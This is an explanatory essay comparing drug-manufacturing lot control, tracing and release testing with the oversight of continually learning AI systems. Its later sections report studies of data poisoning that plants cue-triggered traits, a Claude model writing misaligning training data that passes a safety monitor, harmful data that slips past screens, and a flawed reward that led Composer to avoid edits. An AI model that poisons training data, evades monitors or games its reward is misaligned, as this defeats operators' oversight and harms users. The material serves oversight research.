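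One reply is that the shared state is the product and a memory is a circumstance of its use, like the text of a question. Patients can likewise react differently to identical tablets without the lot being uneven. The comparison is reasonable when the user wrote the memory. It is much weaker when the system wrote it, because the operator's software then determined what to store, how to phrase it and when to retrieve it. An operator that disclaimed all responsibility for memories would therefore be disclaiming responsibility for part of its own product.

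A better reply is that the drug rules require tablets in a lot to match only "within specified limits". Personalised states can likewise be grouped into one lot if the operator specifies limits for a few measured behaviours and leaves everything else free to vary. The assistant may use Anna's favourite programming language and Ben's preferred tone as long as it refuses to write malware for both. The operator needs evidence that the limits hold across memories. Without it, the operator should certify only the shared part and state that the certificate doesn't cover what the system has learned about each user.

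The difficulty grows when the private part consists of weights. A filter can screen out a note based on its text, but no filter can detect from an adapter's weights whether it weakens refusals, so the operator would have to test each adapter's behaviour. This is feasible for an adapter trained for a company with thousands of employees, and each such company could have its own series of lots. But 50,000 individual adapters would need as much testing as 50,000 products, and grouping them under one lot number would only make them appear controlled.

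### How large a lot should be

Every lot needs tests and a decision, so using fewer, larger lots reduces the work. But the size of a faulty lot determines how many people it may have affected and how much the operator has to withdraw. For medicines, the definition of a batch likewise affects the scope of a recall, according to the repost of the FDA's draft.

A simple model shows how these considerations balance. Let each lot last $T$ hours and cost $C$ to test. Faults arise at a rate of $\phi$ per hour, the system serves $\lambda$ requests an hour, and each request served by a faulty state does damage worth $h$. If the operator discovers a fault only at the review that closes the lot, the fault will on average have lasted half the lot. The expected cost per hour is then

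$$\frac{C}{T} + \frac{\phi\lambda h\,T}{2}, \qquad \text{which is lowest at} \qquad T^* = \sqrt{\frac{2C}{\phi\lambda h}}.$$

Suppose testing a lot costs $400, a fault arises once in 1,000 hours, the system serves 10,000 requests an hour, and each affected request causes five cents of damage.

| Length of lot | Testing, per hour | Damage, per hour | Total, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | $80.00 | $1.25 | $81.25 |
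| 24 hours | $16.67 | $6.00 | $22.67 |
| 40 hours | $10.00 | $10.00 | $20.00 |
| 240 hours | $1.67 | $60.00 | $61.67 |

The best lot length is 40 hours, though a daily lot costs only slightly more and is easier to administer. If each affected request did $5 of damage instead of five cents, the best length would fall to 4 hours. It falls only tenfold when damage rises a hundredfold because it is inversely proportional to the square root of the damage per request.

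This arithmetic suits faults such as wrong refund advice. It is a poor guide to harms that are rare and very serious, where no one can estimate $\phi$ or agree on $h$. For those, the operator might instead set a ceiling on exposure, such as 100,000 requests per lot, and accept the testing this requires. But smaller lots also provide less evidence from real use. A 100,000-request lot contains only about ten requests on a topic that comes up once in 10,000. The operator would have to write its own test prompts or pool results from several lots, and it may have released many more lots by the time it had pooled them.

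The model also assumes that a fault ends with its lot. This is often true of tablets, because the next lot consists mostly of fresh powder. A learning system starts each lot from the last state of the previous one, so a fault missed in review carries over into the next lot.

Drug companies face a similar problem when they make proteins with living cells, which may grow in the same tank for a long time and change as they age. Under Q13, the company sets a limit on the cells' age, based on data from cells grown to at least that age, and must be able to trace every batch to its original vials of frozen cells. An AI operator could also borrow this rule by setting a maximum number of updates since the reference version, after testing a system that had gone through at least that many. On reaching the limit, the operator would either evaluate the current state in full and make it the new reference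 version, or return to the old one and lose what the system had learned since then.

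## Tracing inputs through to outputs

The operator of a learning system has to trace in two directions, from an input to the answers it affected and from an answer back to its causes. A tablet maker has to do the same, finding every tablet that contains powder from a bad drum and finding which drums supplied the powder for a tablet that someone complained about. On a continuous line, nothing separates one drum's powder from the next, so the maker relies on measurements of how long material stays in the equipment.

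### How long powder stays in a blender

Particles that enter a blender together leave it at different times, and the residence time distribution, $E(t)$, describes the spread. A fraction $E(t)\,dt$ of the material that enters at one moment leaves between $t$ and $t+dt$ later.

Engineers measure the distribution with a tracer, a substance that is easy to detect at the outlet. In a pulse test, they drop in a small amount all at once and record its concentration $C(t)$ at the outlet until it has all gone. Dividing by the area under that curve gives

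$$E(t) = \frac{C(t)}{\int_0^\infty C(t)\,dt}.$$

In a step test, they switch the inlet for good from powder without tracer to powder with it. The concentration at the outlet, as a share of its final value, then gives the cumulative form of the distribution,

$$F(t) = \int_0^t E(t')\,dt',$$

which is the fraction of material that leaves within time $t$. The mean residence time is $\tau = \int_0^\infty t\,E(t)\,dt$, and the standard deviation $\sigma$ measures how widely the times vary around it.

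*Using Residence Time Distributions (RTDs) to Address the Traceability of Raw Materials* (Engisch and Muzzio, 2015) notes that a pulse test is inaccurate if engineers add the tracer too slowly or stop recording before all of it has come out. The tracer also has to flow like the ingredient it replaces. Under the EMA's text of Q13, it must not react with the other ingredients or change how they stick to the equipment. A company can avoid using a foreign substance by running the step test with a small increase in an ordinary ingredient.

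A measured curve holds only for the conditions of the test. The standards body ASTM warns in its *Standard Guide for Application of Continuous Manufacturing (CM) in the Pharmaceutical Industry* (2023) that changing the flow rate will probably change the distribution. A control system adjusts a line's settings while the line is running, so Engisch and Muzzio want companies to test the whole range they plan to use.

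### A change of raw-material lot

In plug flow, everything that enters at one moment leaves together, like suitcases on a conveyor belt. A well-mixed tank is the opposite extreme. Its contents are so thoroughly stirred that every particle has the same chance of leaving in the next second, however long it has been inside, which gives

$$E(t) = \frac{1}{\tau}e^{-t/\tau}, \qquad F(t) = 1 - e^{-t/\tau}.$$

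Take a blender that behaves like a well-mixed tank with a mean residence time of 120 seconds, and let an operator switch the feed from lot A to lot B. After $t$ seconds, lot B makes up a share $1 - e^{-t/120}$ of the powder at the outlet. That is 39% after one minute, 63% after two and 90% after 4.6 minutes. It reaches 99% when $e^{-t/120} = 0.01$, or

$$t = 120 \ln 100 \approx 553 \text{ seconds},$$

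about 9.2 minutes after the switch. Tablets made from the powder that leaves in between belong to both lots. At 30 kg an hour this is 4.6 kg of powder, enough for some 18,000 tablets of 250 mg. If either lot turns out to be faulty, the company has to recall them. The share of lot A never quite reaches zero in this model, so the company also has to choose a cut-off and defend it.

Most real blenders fall between the two extremes. Engineers often model them as $n$ equal well-mixed tanks, each emptying into the next, with a combined mean residence time of $\tau$:

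$$E(t) = \frac{t^{\,n-1}}{(n-1)!\,(\tau/n)^n}\,e^{-nt/\tau}.$$

One tank gives the formula above, and an infinite number gives plug flow. The variance is $\tau^2/n$, so an engineer who has measured $\tau$ and $\sigma$ can estimate $n$ as $\tau^2/\sigma^2$. With the mean kept at 120 seconds, the amount of mixed powder depends heavily on $n$:

| Tanks in series | Lot B reaches 1% | Lot B reaches 99% | Mixed powder at 30 kg an hour |
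|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 second | 553 seconds | 4.6 kg |
| 3 | 17 seconds | 336 seconds | 2.7 kg |
| 10 | 50 seconds | 225 seconds | 1.5 kg |
| Plug flow | 120 seconds | 120 seconds | None |

Plug flow, in which material leaves in the order it entered, would make tracing trivial, but it would also carry every surge from the feeders into the tablets. In Engisch and Muzzio's simulations, a blender with a broad distribution of residence times smoothed out rapid fluctuations in the feed, while one with a narrow distribution only delayed them. Manufacturers therefore accept some mixing between lots to get a uniform product.

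### Following powder through the whole line

The powder leaving a blender now is a mixture of what went in one second ago, two seconds ago and so on, each in proportion to the fraction of material that takes that long. Convolution turns this into a prediction of the exit stream:

$$C_{\text{out}}(t) = \int_0^t C_{\text{in}}(t-t')\,E(t')\,dt'.$$

Engineers combine machines in the same way. If half of the powder takes one minute to cross the blender and half takes two, and the press then holds half of it for three minutes and half for four, a quarter comes out as tablets after four minutes, half after five and a quarter after six. Engineers can also use the curve to trace a tablet back to its powder. A tablet that leaves at noon consists of powder that entered four to six minutes earlier, and the feeder records show which drums were in use then.

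The calculation assumes that the line is linear, meaning that doubling the amount of an ingredient at the inlet doubles the amount at the outlet, and that no ingredient changes how the others flow.

Engisch and Muzzio applied the method to a tablet line at Rutgers University, with feeders, a mill, a blender and a press. They used a residence time curve measured on a continuous blender and set the boundaries of a lot change at 0.5% and 99.5%. The new lot first appeared at the outlet after 30 seconds, and the old lot was gone by 160 seconds. At 30 kg an hour, the 130 seconds in between amount to about 1 kg of powder, which a company could discard or release as a small separate batch. If it did neither, a recall of one batch might have to include the batches before and after it.

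Another of Engisch and Muzzio's blender curves has a mean of 68.8 seconds and a standard deviation of 22.4 seconds, so that blender behaves like about nine tanks in series. A single well-mixed tank with the same mean would have produced around 3 kg of mixed powder. These figures cover only the blender. The press holds powder for longer, and tracing a tablet to a particular drum also requires a curve for each feeder, which they left out of their example for simplicity.

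Their method also shows how often a sensor must take readings. A clump of drug in the feed may pass an inlet sensor in an instant, but the blender spreads it out, making it easier to detect downstream. Engisch and Muzzio recommend three to five readings within a period of $2\sigma$, which for this blender means one every 9 to 15 seconds.

Drug companies have since used such models. *Development and Use of a Residence Time Distribution (RTD) Model Control Strategy* (Hurley, Tantuccio et al., 2022) describes how a team at Merck made a residence time model part of a product's control strategy. Earlier models had mostly been used for monitoring.

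### Logging what each answer read

A retrieval store is easier to trace than a blender, because documents don't mix. The software fetches particular passages for each answer, and it can write down which. For the shop's refund assistant, an entry in the log might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | R-88213, Wednesday 10:42 |
| Shared state | Top hash f6204ce3 |
| Index snapshot | I-0417 |
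| Passages retrieved | Refund policy v7, passage 3; delivery FAQ v2, passage 1 |
| Memory entries read | M-19 |
| Tool results | Order lookup, with a hash of the result |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7, seed 5521 |
| Written afterwards | Memory entry M-20 |

If somebody discovers that version 7 of the refund policy promised refunds for 90 days instead of 30, the shop can search the log for that version and find every answer that had it in context. Once the shop removes version 7 from the index, no later search can retrieve it, so there is no nine-minute delay before the removal takes effect. The shop can also start from a customer's complaint, trace it to request R-88213, and see which passages the assistant read.

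Investigators need the index snapshot as well as the document identifiers, because an answer can be wrong due to something the assistant didn't read. If the software fetches the five closest passages and a new FAQ page pushes the refund policy into sixth place, the policy won't appear in the log. With the snapshots from both days, an investigator can run the same search on the old index and see what dropped out.

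A passage in the context window also isn't necessarily the cause of a wrong answer. The model may have ignored it or might have made the same mistake without it. To find out, the investigator can restore the logged state, generate the answer many times with and without the passage, and compare the error rates. A single rerun would prove little, but forty-five wrong answers out of fifty with the passage and two out of fifty without it would be strong evidence that the passage caused the error.

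Tracing takes more steps when the system writes to its own memory store. If the assistant read version 7 and then noted in memory entry M-20 that this customer has 90 days, deleting version 7 leaves the error in place. Each entry therefore needs the identifiers of everything in the context window when the system wrote it, so that the shop can trace the policy to the notes and from those notes to any later ones. This will identify too many notes, since a note written after reading twenty documents will be linked to all twenty, even if perhaps only one mattered. After several rounds, much of the store may trace back to any given document. The shop would then have to treat the suspect notes as possibly affected until a test shows otherwise.

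Such a log is detailed and often private, so the operator has to decide, within the law, who may read it and how long to keep it.

### Which examples reached which checkpoint

Training on each example slightly adjusts many or all of the model's weights, and these adjustments add up without leaving a list of the examples used. An operator can still keep a data lineage log that records, for each update, the starting checkpoint, the examples used and their order, the filters they passed, and the version of the reward function.

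The log reliably shows which examples could have affected an answer. An example that entered at update 12 can have affected the weights behind any answer from checkpoint 12 onwards, but none before. An answer from checkpoint 40 may have been influenced by any example in the first forty updates, as well as by the original training. That history is much longer than a tablet's history in the blender, which covers a few minutes.

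Stored checkpoints help narrow this down. The investigator can run the problem prompts on a checkpoint from halfway through the period, see whether the behaviour is already there, and repeat the test on the half in which it first appeared. Even with 432 checkpoints, the most that Cursor's schedule allows in ninety days, nine rounds are enough to find the update that introduced the behaviour. The operator can then rerun that update from the preceding checkpoint, leaving out groups of suspect examples, and test the results. This works well for a sudden change that persists, but a slow decline like the fall in Composer's editing rate has no first bad checkpoint. Each round also needs enough prompts to tell a real difference from chance.

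### Estimating the influence of one example

The most direct way to learn what one example did is to retrain the model without it, but this quickly takes too much computation. *LoRIF* (2026) describes such a check on a set of only 1,024 training sequences. Because training is partly random, each comparison had to be averaged over 50 random seeds. Testing the removal of 50 examples one at a time therefore took $50 \times (1 + 50) = 2{,}550$ training runs.

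Influence functions estimate the result without retraining. They use the loss $L$, which measures how badly the model predicts a text, and its gradient, which shows how small changes to the weights would raise or lower that loss. For a training example $z$ and an answer $z'$, the influence is

$$I(z, z') = \nabla L(z')^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z),$$

where $H$, the Hessian, describes how the training loss curves around the current weights. If the score is high and positive, removing $z$ should make the answer less likely. Large models have far too many weights for anyone to calculate $H$ exactly, so researchers use approximations. The formula also assumes that training has settled at a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true of neural networks and hardly ever will be of a system that keeps learning.

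Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested three approximations on cases where they had a good idea of the right answer. They trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, removed all the sentences with a certain property, trained again, and kept the test questions that only the first model got right. An accurate method should trace those answers to the removed sentences. The researchers looked at the ten sentences that each method ranked highest:

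| What the model had learned | Best share of the top ten with the property |
|---|---|
| Which quantifiers can follow "there is" or "there are" | 86% |
| Word order in certain questions | Up to 51% |
| Words such as "anymore" that need a negation | Up to 51% |
| Matching "himself" or "herself" to its noun | 30% |
| Facts, from a general collection of texts | 35% |
| Facts, from Wikipedia | 26% |

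For a fact such as Paris being the capital of France, the top ten were mostly sentences mentioning only one of the two names. Some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." A simple keyword search found the "himself" sentences every time. The percentages also come from a favourable set-up. The method compared the correct answer with a matching wrong one, and an investigator won't always have such a pair.

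Part of the trouble may be that facts have no clear source. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences that named both parts of a fact, and many that named only one, the Wikipedia model's accuracy on facts with enough support in the data fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The model could evidently still get many of those answers from indirect evidence or by guessing well. Larger models don't obviously do better. Sindlinger and colleagues cite 2025 work by Ruis and colleagues on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, where supporting documents reached the top 500 in only 30–55% of cases.

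Tracing becomes less accurate when many documents repeat the same fact. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a model invented facts, so that only their own documents could be the source. With one document per fact, the method TRAK found about 90% of the sources. With fifty differently worded documents per fact, it found less than 10%, and the more robust EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%. This suggests that tracing will be difficult with live feedback, where thousands of users may teach a system the same thing in different words.

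Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to two choices that are easy to change. The methods averaged their scores over a whole document, although only a few tokens carried the fact. The usual loss also gives little weight to tokens that the model already predicts well. If $p$ is the probability the model gives to the right token, then

$$\nabla L_{\text{usual}} = (1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{log-odds}},$$

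so a token predicted with 99% confidence counts for a hundredth of what it would under the log-odds version. Using log-odds and scoring only the strongest tokens raised the share of sources found by 35 to 72 percentage points. Keyword search did well throughout, though the invented facts contained unusual words that made its job easy.

Methods can also give different results because they estimate different effects. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a small image classifier for which they could calculate the effects exactly. Removing an example and changing its weight produced different rankings of the most influential examples, and approximation error could not explain the difference. An operator who wants to know whether something would have happened if a rating had never been used needs a method that estimates the effect of removing it. A method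 that estimates the effect of giving the rating slightly less weight may produce a different list.

Researchers usually score these methods by how well they predict the effects of real retraining. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026), for instance, uses 100 models for this test, each trained on a random half of the data. Results for language models are mixed at best, and *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates matched the effects of real changes only weakly. An influence score is a reasonable way to decide which examples to examine first, but it is far too weak to establish who or what caused a harmful answer. An operator who deletes only the top ten examples may well leave the cause in place.

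### Lessons that don't wash out

In the blender example, 99% of the old lot has left after 9.2 minutes, even if no one traces it. But whether a training example's influence on a model ever disappears depends on how the operator updates the weights.

One kind of update does behave like a blender. Suppose that every day the operator trains a fresh model $m_k$ from the reference version, using only that day's data, and serves a running average of the results:

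$$\bar\theta_k = \beta\,\bar\theta_{k-1} + (1-\beta)\,m_k.$$

With $\beta = 0.9$, each day's model starts with a 10% share of the average and loses a tenth of its remaining share each day. After 44 days, its share has fallen to 1% of its initial value. This is a discrete version of the well-mixed tank, so the operator could calculate a residence time for each day's data. However, useful lessons fade as fast as harmful ones, and a smaller share of the weights doesn't guarantee a proportionally smaller effect on behaviour.

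Ordinary training starts each update from the result of the last. If update $k$ has gradient $g_k$ and step size $\eta$, the weights after $K$ updates are

$$\theta_K = \theta_0 - \eta\,(g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_K).$$

The first update counts as much as the latest, however many come in between. Averaging the run's checkpoints doesn't help, because each checkpoint already contains all the earlier updates. An update's share in the average after $j$ further steps is $1-\beta^{\,j+1}$, which rises towards 100%. The share grows like that of a new lot entering a blender, but the operator wanted it to shrink like that of the old lot leaving.

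Many training programs also use weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step, but with typical settings (a step size of 0.00001 and a decay rate of 0.1) it would take about 690,000 steps to halve an old adjustment. Later training can cancel the adjustment much sooner, or reinforce it. Unlike powder in a blender, which doesn't affect what the feeders deliver, an early example changes what the model says, which changes how users react and therefore the data for the next update.

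An operator could directly measure how long learning persists with a tracer test, by teaching an offline copy of the system a harmless invented fact and asking about it after every update. But a tracer must behave like the material it stands in for, and a single fact may fade at a different rate from a habit built up by thousands of approving clicks. The result would also hold only for the particular training that followed.

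### When clean data strengthens the poison

Adding good training data may not dilute the effect of a few bad examples the way adding clean powder dilutes a contaminant. A gram of contaminant makes up 100 parts per million of 10 kg of powder but 10 parts per million of 100 kg, so each tablet made from the larger batch contains less of it.

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases where adding clean training data made a trait appear more often. The researchers fine-tuned small language models on "poisoned" examples connected with some trait, such as answering in German, and on clean examples without it. In one experiment, a model trained only on the poisoned examples never answered in German. When the researchers added clean data to the same poisoned examples, the model answered in German in up to 72% of its replies, but only if the prompt contained a particular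 cue. In another experiment, adding clean data raised the rate of misaligned answers from 6.7% to 15.7% when the prompt contained a cue, while the rate stayed low under an ordinary prompt.

Their explanation is statistical. In the poisoned examples, the cue always appears with a certain kind of task, so training can't separate the two and tends to link the trait with the task. The clean examples show the task without the trait, which leaves the cue as the better predictor of the trait. Similarly, if a patient had only ever eaten nuts and shellfish together and had reacted each time, a few meals of shellfish alone with no reaction would point to the nuts.

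Apart from a small image classifier, the experiments behind this finding used two small models and data that the researchers had constructed, and they didn't cover pretraining or full fine-tuning of larger models. Earlier studies that Clarke and colleagues review found that clean data sometimes weakened a poison and sometimes made no difference. Even so, an operator can no longer assume that clean data will dilute a poison, and the linearity that makes convolution work for powders doesn't hold here. An investigator who trains a model on the suspect examples alone and sees nothing wrong may wrongly rule them out. The lineage log therefore has to show which examples went into training together.

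Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising anything in the training text that reveals its source, because the model could learn to use it as a cue, though they haven't tested this remedy. A lineage log should therefore store source labels alongside the training text rather than in it.

Screening inputs is not a dependable substitute for tracing them. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, instructed a Claude model to write training data that would misalign a small research model and still pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Claude could practise against the monitor and succeeded after enough attempts. The test deliberately favoured the attacker, the monitor is only one of several defences, and Anthropic never deployed the resulting models. Most people who feed data to a live system have no such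 access to its filters, but a patient attacker could learn something from which contributions seem to take effect.

A screen can also miss harmful data that nobody designed to evade it. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports on two sets of training texts that contained false statements. Only one set misaligned the model. Two automatic screens flagged at most 2.25% of the texts on any one topic and could not tell the sets apart, although they flagged 76% and 96% of a set of openly harmful medical advice. The false statements contained nothing that looked dangerous, and the damage became visible only in the trained model's behaviour.

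## Testing and releasing a succession of updates

Screening can miss harmful training data, so an operator also has to test what each update does to the system's behaviour. An operator that updates its system every five hours has to decide about 34 times a week whether to release an update, and small errors in those decisions can accumulate. Drug makers that use continuous production lines have to make a similar choice between demonstrating once that a process works and demonstrating it again in every lot.

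### Fixed validation lots and continuous verification

Before a company sells a medicine, it has to validate the manufacturing process, which means showing that it reliably makes an acceptable product. Traditionally, the company makes a fixed number of validation batches, often three, and tests them more thoroughly than usual. In continuous process verification, the company instead collects data throughout every run and must use them to show that the process stayed in a state of control the whole time.

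The EMA's text of Q13 allows either approach, and its worked examples use both. In one, a company that makes a drug substance in chemical reactors validates the process for launch with a fixed number of batches, all made between a single start-up and shutdown. When it later wants longer runs, it switches to continuous verification, and the data from each longer batch help to validate that batch. In the tablet example, the company uses continuous verification from the start. It can justify this because it has run a similar line before, it developed the product on the commercial equipment, and it takes measurements very frequently.

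Fixed batches are least informative about long runs. Q13 warns that a long run can develop problems that shorter runs did not show, for example because equipment heats up or material builds up inside it. An AI evaluation before release has the same weakness. Continuous verification suits a learning system better, but the tablet company needed experience before it could use it. An operator with no record of earlier updates should probably evaluate its first several lots in full before relying on monitoring.

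### Releasing a lot from live measurements

In real-time release testing, measurements taken during production replace tests on the finished product, so a company can release a batch without waiting for laboratory results. Q13 makes this optional. A company that uses it must describe the reference test that each live measurement replaces and plan for gaps in the data, such as when someone recalibrates a probe. It must also investigate results that are merely trending towards failure. Some properties still need laboratory tests. On a line that makes protein medicines, for example, sensors can measure acidity and protein concentration but not potency.

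For the shop's refund assistant, an automatic grader could score a sample of live answers. Human review would serve as the reference test, and the shop would regularly check that the grader and the reviewers agree. If the grader failed for two hours, the shop could store the answers and score them later. An AI system's tendency to help with a dangerous pathogen is more like potency, in that the operator has to test it separately because live requests on the subject are too rare to measure it.

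Unlike a drug company, which can hold tablets back until the data are in, an operator can't take back an answer that a customer has read. The operator can get closer to real-time release by running the new state "in shadow", which means sending it copies of live requests and passing its answers to the grader while users still get answers from the old state. Shadow testing can't show how users would have reacted to the new answers. It is also unsuitable for an agent that sends emails or moves money, unless the operator replaces the tools for those actions with simulations.

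### A release gate, step by step

A release gate is the procedure that a proposed update must pass before it reaches users. Cursor's five-hour cycle includes a simple one. A fuller version for a learning assistant might work like this:

1. **Candidate.** The operator copies the updated system, switches off learning and memory writing in the copy, and hashes every component. The copy includes the prompt and retrieval index that the update will run with.
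2. **Test suite.** The operator runs a fixed core of tests, some prompts aimed at whatever the update changed, and some prompts that nobody has used before.
3. **Comparison.** It runs the reference version on the same prompts and checks each difference against a margin declared in advance.
4. **Decision.** It releases the candidate, rejects it or waits for more evidence.
5. **Record.** It stores the top hash, the results, the grader's version, the decision and the name of whoever made it.

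An operator that waits for more results, checks them every hour and stops as soon as they look good will approve too many updates, because each check is another chance for an update to pass by luck. Statisticians handle this with group sequential tests, which fix the number of checks beforehand and divide the permitted error among them.

The record should also include rejected candidates, because an outsider will interpret a passing result differently if the operator tried one version of an update than if it tried twenty and released the one that passed.

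### How small losses add up

If the gate approves any update that scores at most 0.5 points below its predecessor, all 34 updates in a week could pass and, in the worst case, leave the system $34 \times 0.5 = 17$ points lower. If the changes were random, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 points, they would mostly cancel, and the typical change over the week would be about $0.5\sqrt{34} \approx 2.9$ points. But a flawed reward pushes in the same direction each time, as it did when Composer began to avoid edits. Comparing every candidate with a fixed reference version, instead of its predecessor, limits the total fall to 0.5 points, apart from errors in the tests.

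Drug regulators call this problem bio-creep. A company can win approval for a new drug by showing that it is not much worse than an existing one. If each new drug is compared only with the one before it, effectiveness can decline from drug to drug. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied whether the same would happen to medical software that keeps learning. The FDA had proposed letting manufacturers agree on a procedure for changes in advance and then release updates without further review, but it had not specified what the procedure should be.

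Feng and colleagues simulated software that classifies patients as having a condition or not. They measured its sensitivity (the share of sick patients it identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). An update was acceptable if it was better on one measure and no more than 5 points worse on the other. They compared six approval policies:

- *Fixed* never approves an update.
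- *Blind* approves all of them.
- *Baseline* tests each candidate against the original version.
- *Reset* tests it against the version now in use.
- *BAC* tests it against every version approved so far and limits the expected number of bad approvals.
- *BABR* makes similar comparisons but limits bad approvals relative to proven improvements.

In one simulation, the manufacturer's proposals slowly got worse. Each was 2.5 points worse than the current version on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse switched with each proposal. Every proposal was therefore acceptable by itself, but after two of them both measures were 1.25 points lower. In another simulation, the proposals improved for fifteen rounds, then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. The table gives the average sensitivity of the version in use at the end.

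| Policy | Proposals slowly worsen | Proposals improve, then fluctuate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Blind | No better than guessing | 71.1% |
| Baseline | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Reset | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% |

Reset failed when the proposals slowly worsened. It approved only about nine updates in 200 rounds, but those lowered sensitivity by more than 7 points and specificity by nearly 7. Baseline prevented that decline but did badly in the other simulation. Once the software had become much better than the original, a candidate could lose most of the gain and still compare well with the original, so Baseline approved 42 updates, both good and bad.

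A fixed reference version therefore sets a minimum but doesn't protect improvements above it. An assistant that has gained 10 points since its reference version could lose all 10 in one update and still be within the operator's limits. BAC avoids both failures because it requires a candidate to be acceptable compared with every earlier release. For a system with hundreds of releases, an operator could make fewer comparisons by testing each candidate only against the reference version and the best release so far on each important measure.

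The simulations used simple classifiers with two measures and known correct answers, and each was repeated only 50 times. A general assistant has dozens of relevant properties, and graders disagree about many of them. The qualitative result should still carry over, because it follows from the arithmetic of repeated comparisons and doesn't depend on what the software does. Feng and colleagues also expect the risk to be greater for software than for drugs, because software can be changed much more quickly.

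### Thirty-four decisions a week

Suppose the gate blocks an update whenever a test detects a significant decline, and the test has a 5% false-alarm rate. If all 34 updates in a week are good, the chance that the gate wrongly blocks at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^{34} \approx 83\%.$$

If an alarm from any one test blocks an update, adding tests makes the gate block more good updates. With 20 independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, it will block 64% of them.

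A wrongly blocked update is usually a small loss, because the next candidate can contain the same improvements. In one simulation by Feng and colleagues, a model kept training on accumulating data. Under BAC, it finished only about half a point below the version that Blind had approved, but it took longer to get there, and its average sensitivity over the whole run was about 10 points lower.

Rerunning a failed test in case it was a false alarm makes a bad update more likely to pass. If a bad update has a 5% chance of passing each test, it has a 14% chance of passing at least one of three independent tests. In an equivalence test, where the operator has to prove that the update is acceptable, 5% is the chance of approving an update whose true effect is right at the acceptable limit. An operator that tested 34 such updates once each would release 1.7 of them on average.

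To keep the chance of any bad approval in the week below 5%, the operator could divide the 5% equally and allow each test 0.15%. It would then need about 2.4 times as many prompts per test to keep the same power. But this only works for a known number of tests, and a learning system has no planned last update. The operator could give test number $t$ a shrinking share,

$$\alpha_t = \frac{6}{\pi^2 t^2} \times 5\%,$$

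because these shares add up to 5% however long the series lasts. By the 34th test, though, the share is down to 0.0026%, and hardly any update could produce evidence strong enough to pass. Statisticians call this alpha-death.

Online error control is a family of methods for series of tests with no planned end. One of them, alpha-investing, treats the permitted error as money. Each test costs some of it, and certain events bring some back. BAC uses a moving window of $W$ updates and keeps

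$$\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{window}} \alpha_i \le \alpha,$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the chance that test $i$ approves an unacceptable update. When a test drops out of the window, the policy can spend its share again. Feng and colleagues used $\alpha = 0.2$ and $W = 15$, so the expected number of bad approvals in any window was at most 0.2, and each test could spend about 1.3% on average.

Under BABR, the manufacturer earns extra allowance by proving that an approved version is better than the last proven benchmark. Approval alone doesn't earn any, since that would let a manufacturer collect allowance by switching back and forth between two nearly identical versions.

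The guarantees depend on conditions staying roughly the same. Feng and colleagues also simulated candidates that were worse on average but looked better at certain times, as an assistant trained on holiday returns might in January. BAC then approved some of them, and its final specificity averaged 63%, compared with 77% for the original version. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses this problem and confirms that the earlier methods control errors only if the data distribution stays the same. For a popular assistant, the distribution probably changes within weeks.

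Even under constant conditions, no automatic policy can control errors forever without giving up much of the improvement. Feng and colleagues suggest approving routine updates automatically and having human experts do a comprehensive analysis every couple of years. An AI operator working at Cursor's pace would release about 3,500 updates in two years, so it would need the full analysis much more often.

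### When updates fit the test

An operator that uses the same test set all year will gradually select updates that do well on those particular prompts. Suppose 34 candidates all have a true accuracy of 90%, make unrelated mistakes and take the same 1,000-prompt test. Chance alone gives their scores a standard deviation of about 0.95 points, and the highest score will on average be about 92%. An operator that releases the top scorer will report that figure, but the model will still be 90% accurate on new prompts.

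This can happen without anyone cheating. When engineers look at the failures, adjust the reward and try again, each adjustment carries a little information about the test into the system. The error guarantees described above therefore require the operator to test each candidate only on data collected after proposing it.

Feng and colleagues mention two methods designed for reused tests. Blum and Hardt's "ladder" (2015), made for machine learning competitions, gives a new score only when an entry beats the previous best by a set amount, and otherwise repeats the old score. A competitor who makes tiny changes therefore can't tell which of them happened to help on the hidden test. The "reusable holdout" of Dwork and colleagues (2015) compares a model's result on the training data with its result on the hidden data. It returns only the training result if the two are close, and otherwise returns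 the hidden result with random noise added. It can give a limited number of these noisy results before the operator needs new hidden data.

Feng and colleagues point out that both methods are limited because old data can't test an update that relies on new kinds of input. For example, a hidden test created before an assistant gained access to email contains no emails.

Fresh prompts solve both problems but cost more. For refunds, customers send new questions every day, so someone only has to grade the answers. For malware or pathogens, experts have to keep writing new prompts, or an outside evaluator can hold a private supply. Fresh prompts may be harder or easier than last week's, so raw scores aren't comparable over time. If the operator also runs the reference version on the new prompts, differences in difficulty affect both sets of scores and largely cancel out in the comparison. The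 operator then has to keep the reference version running and pay for twice as many answers.

### Testing where a system is heading

A release gate tests a state only after the system has reached it. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that evaluators of learning systems should study trajectories, or how behaviour changes as a system gains experience. Their two goals are to map the behaviours a system can reach and to forecast how a particular copy's behaviour will change.

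One proposal for mapping is to run many copies of a system in parallel through long series of sandboxed sessions, with learning left on. Evaluators can write the inputs themselves, which suits adversarial tests, use simulated users who react to the system's answers, or let the system choose its own next task. Feedback can come from rules, simulated people or the system's own reflections. At regular intervals, the evaluators pause each copy's learning, run ordinary tests and then let the copy continue.

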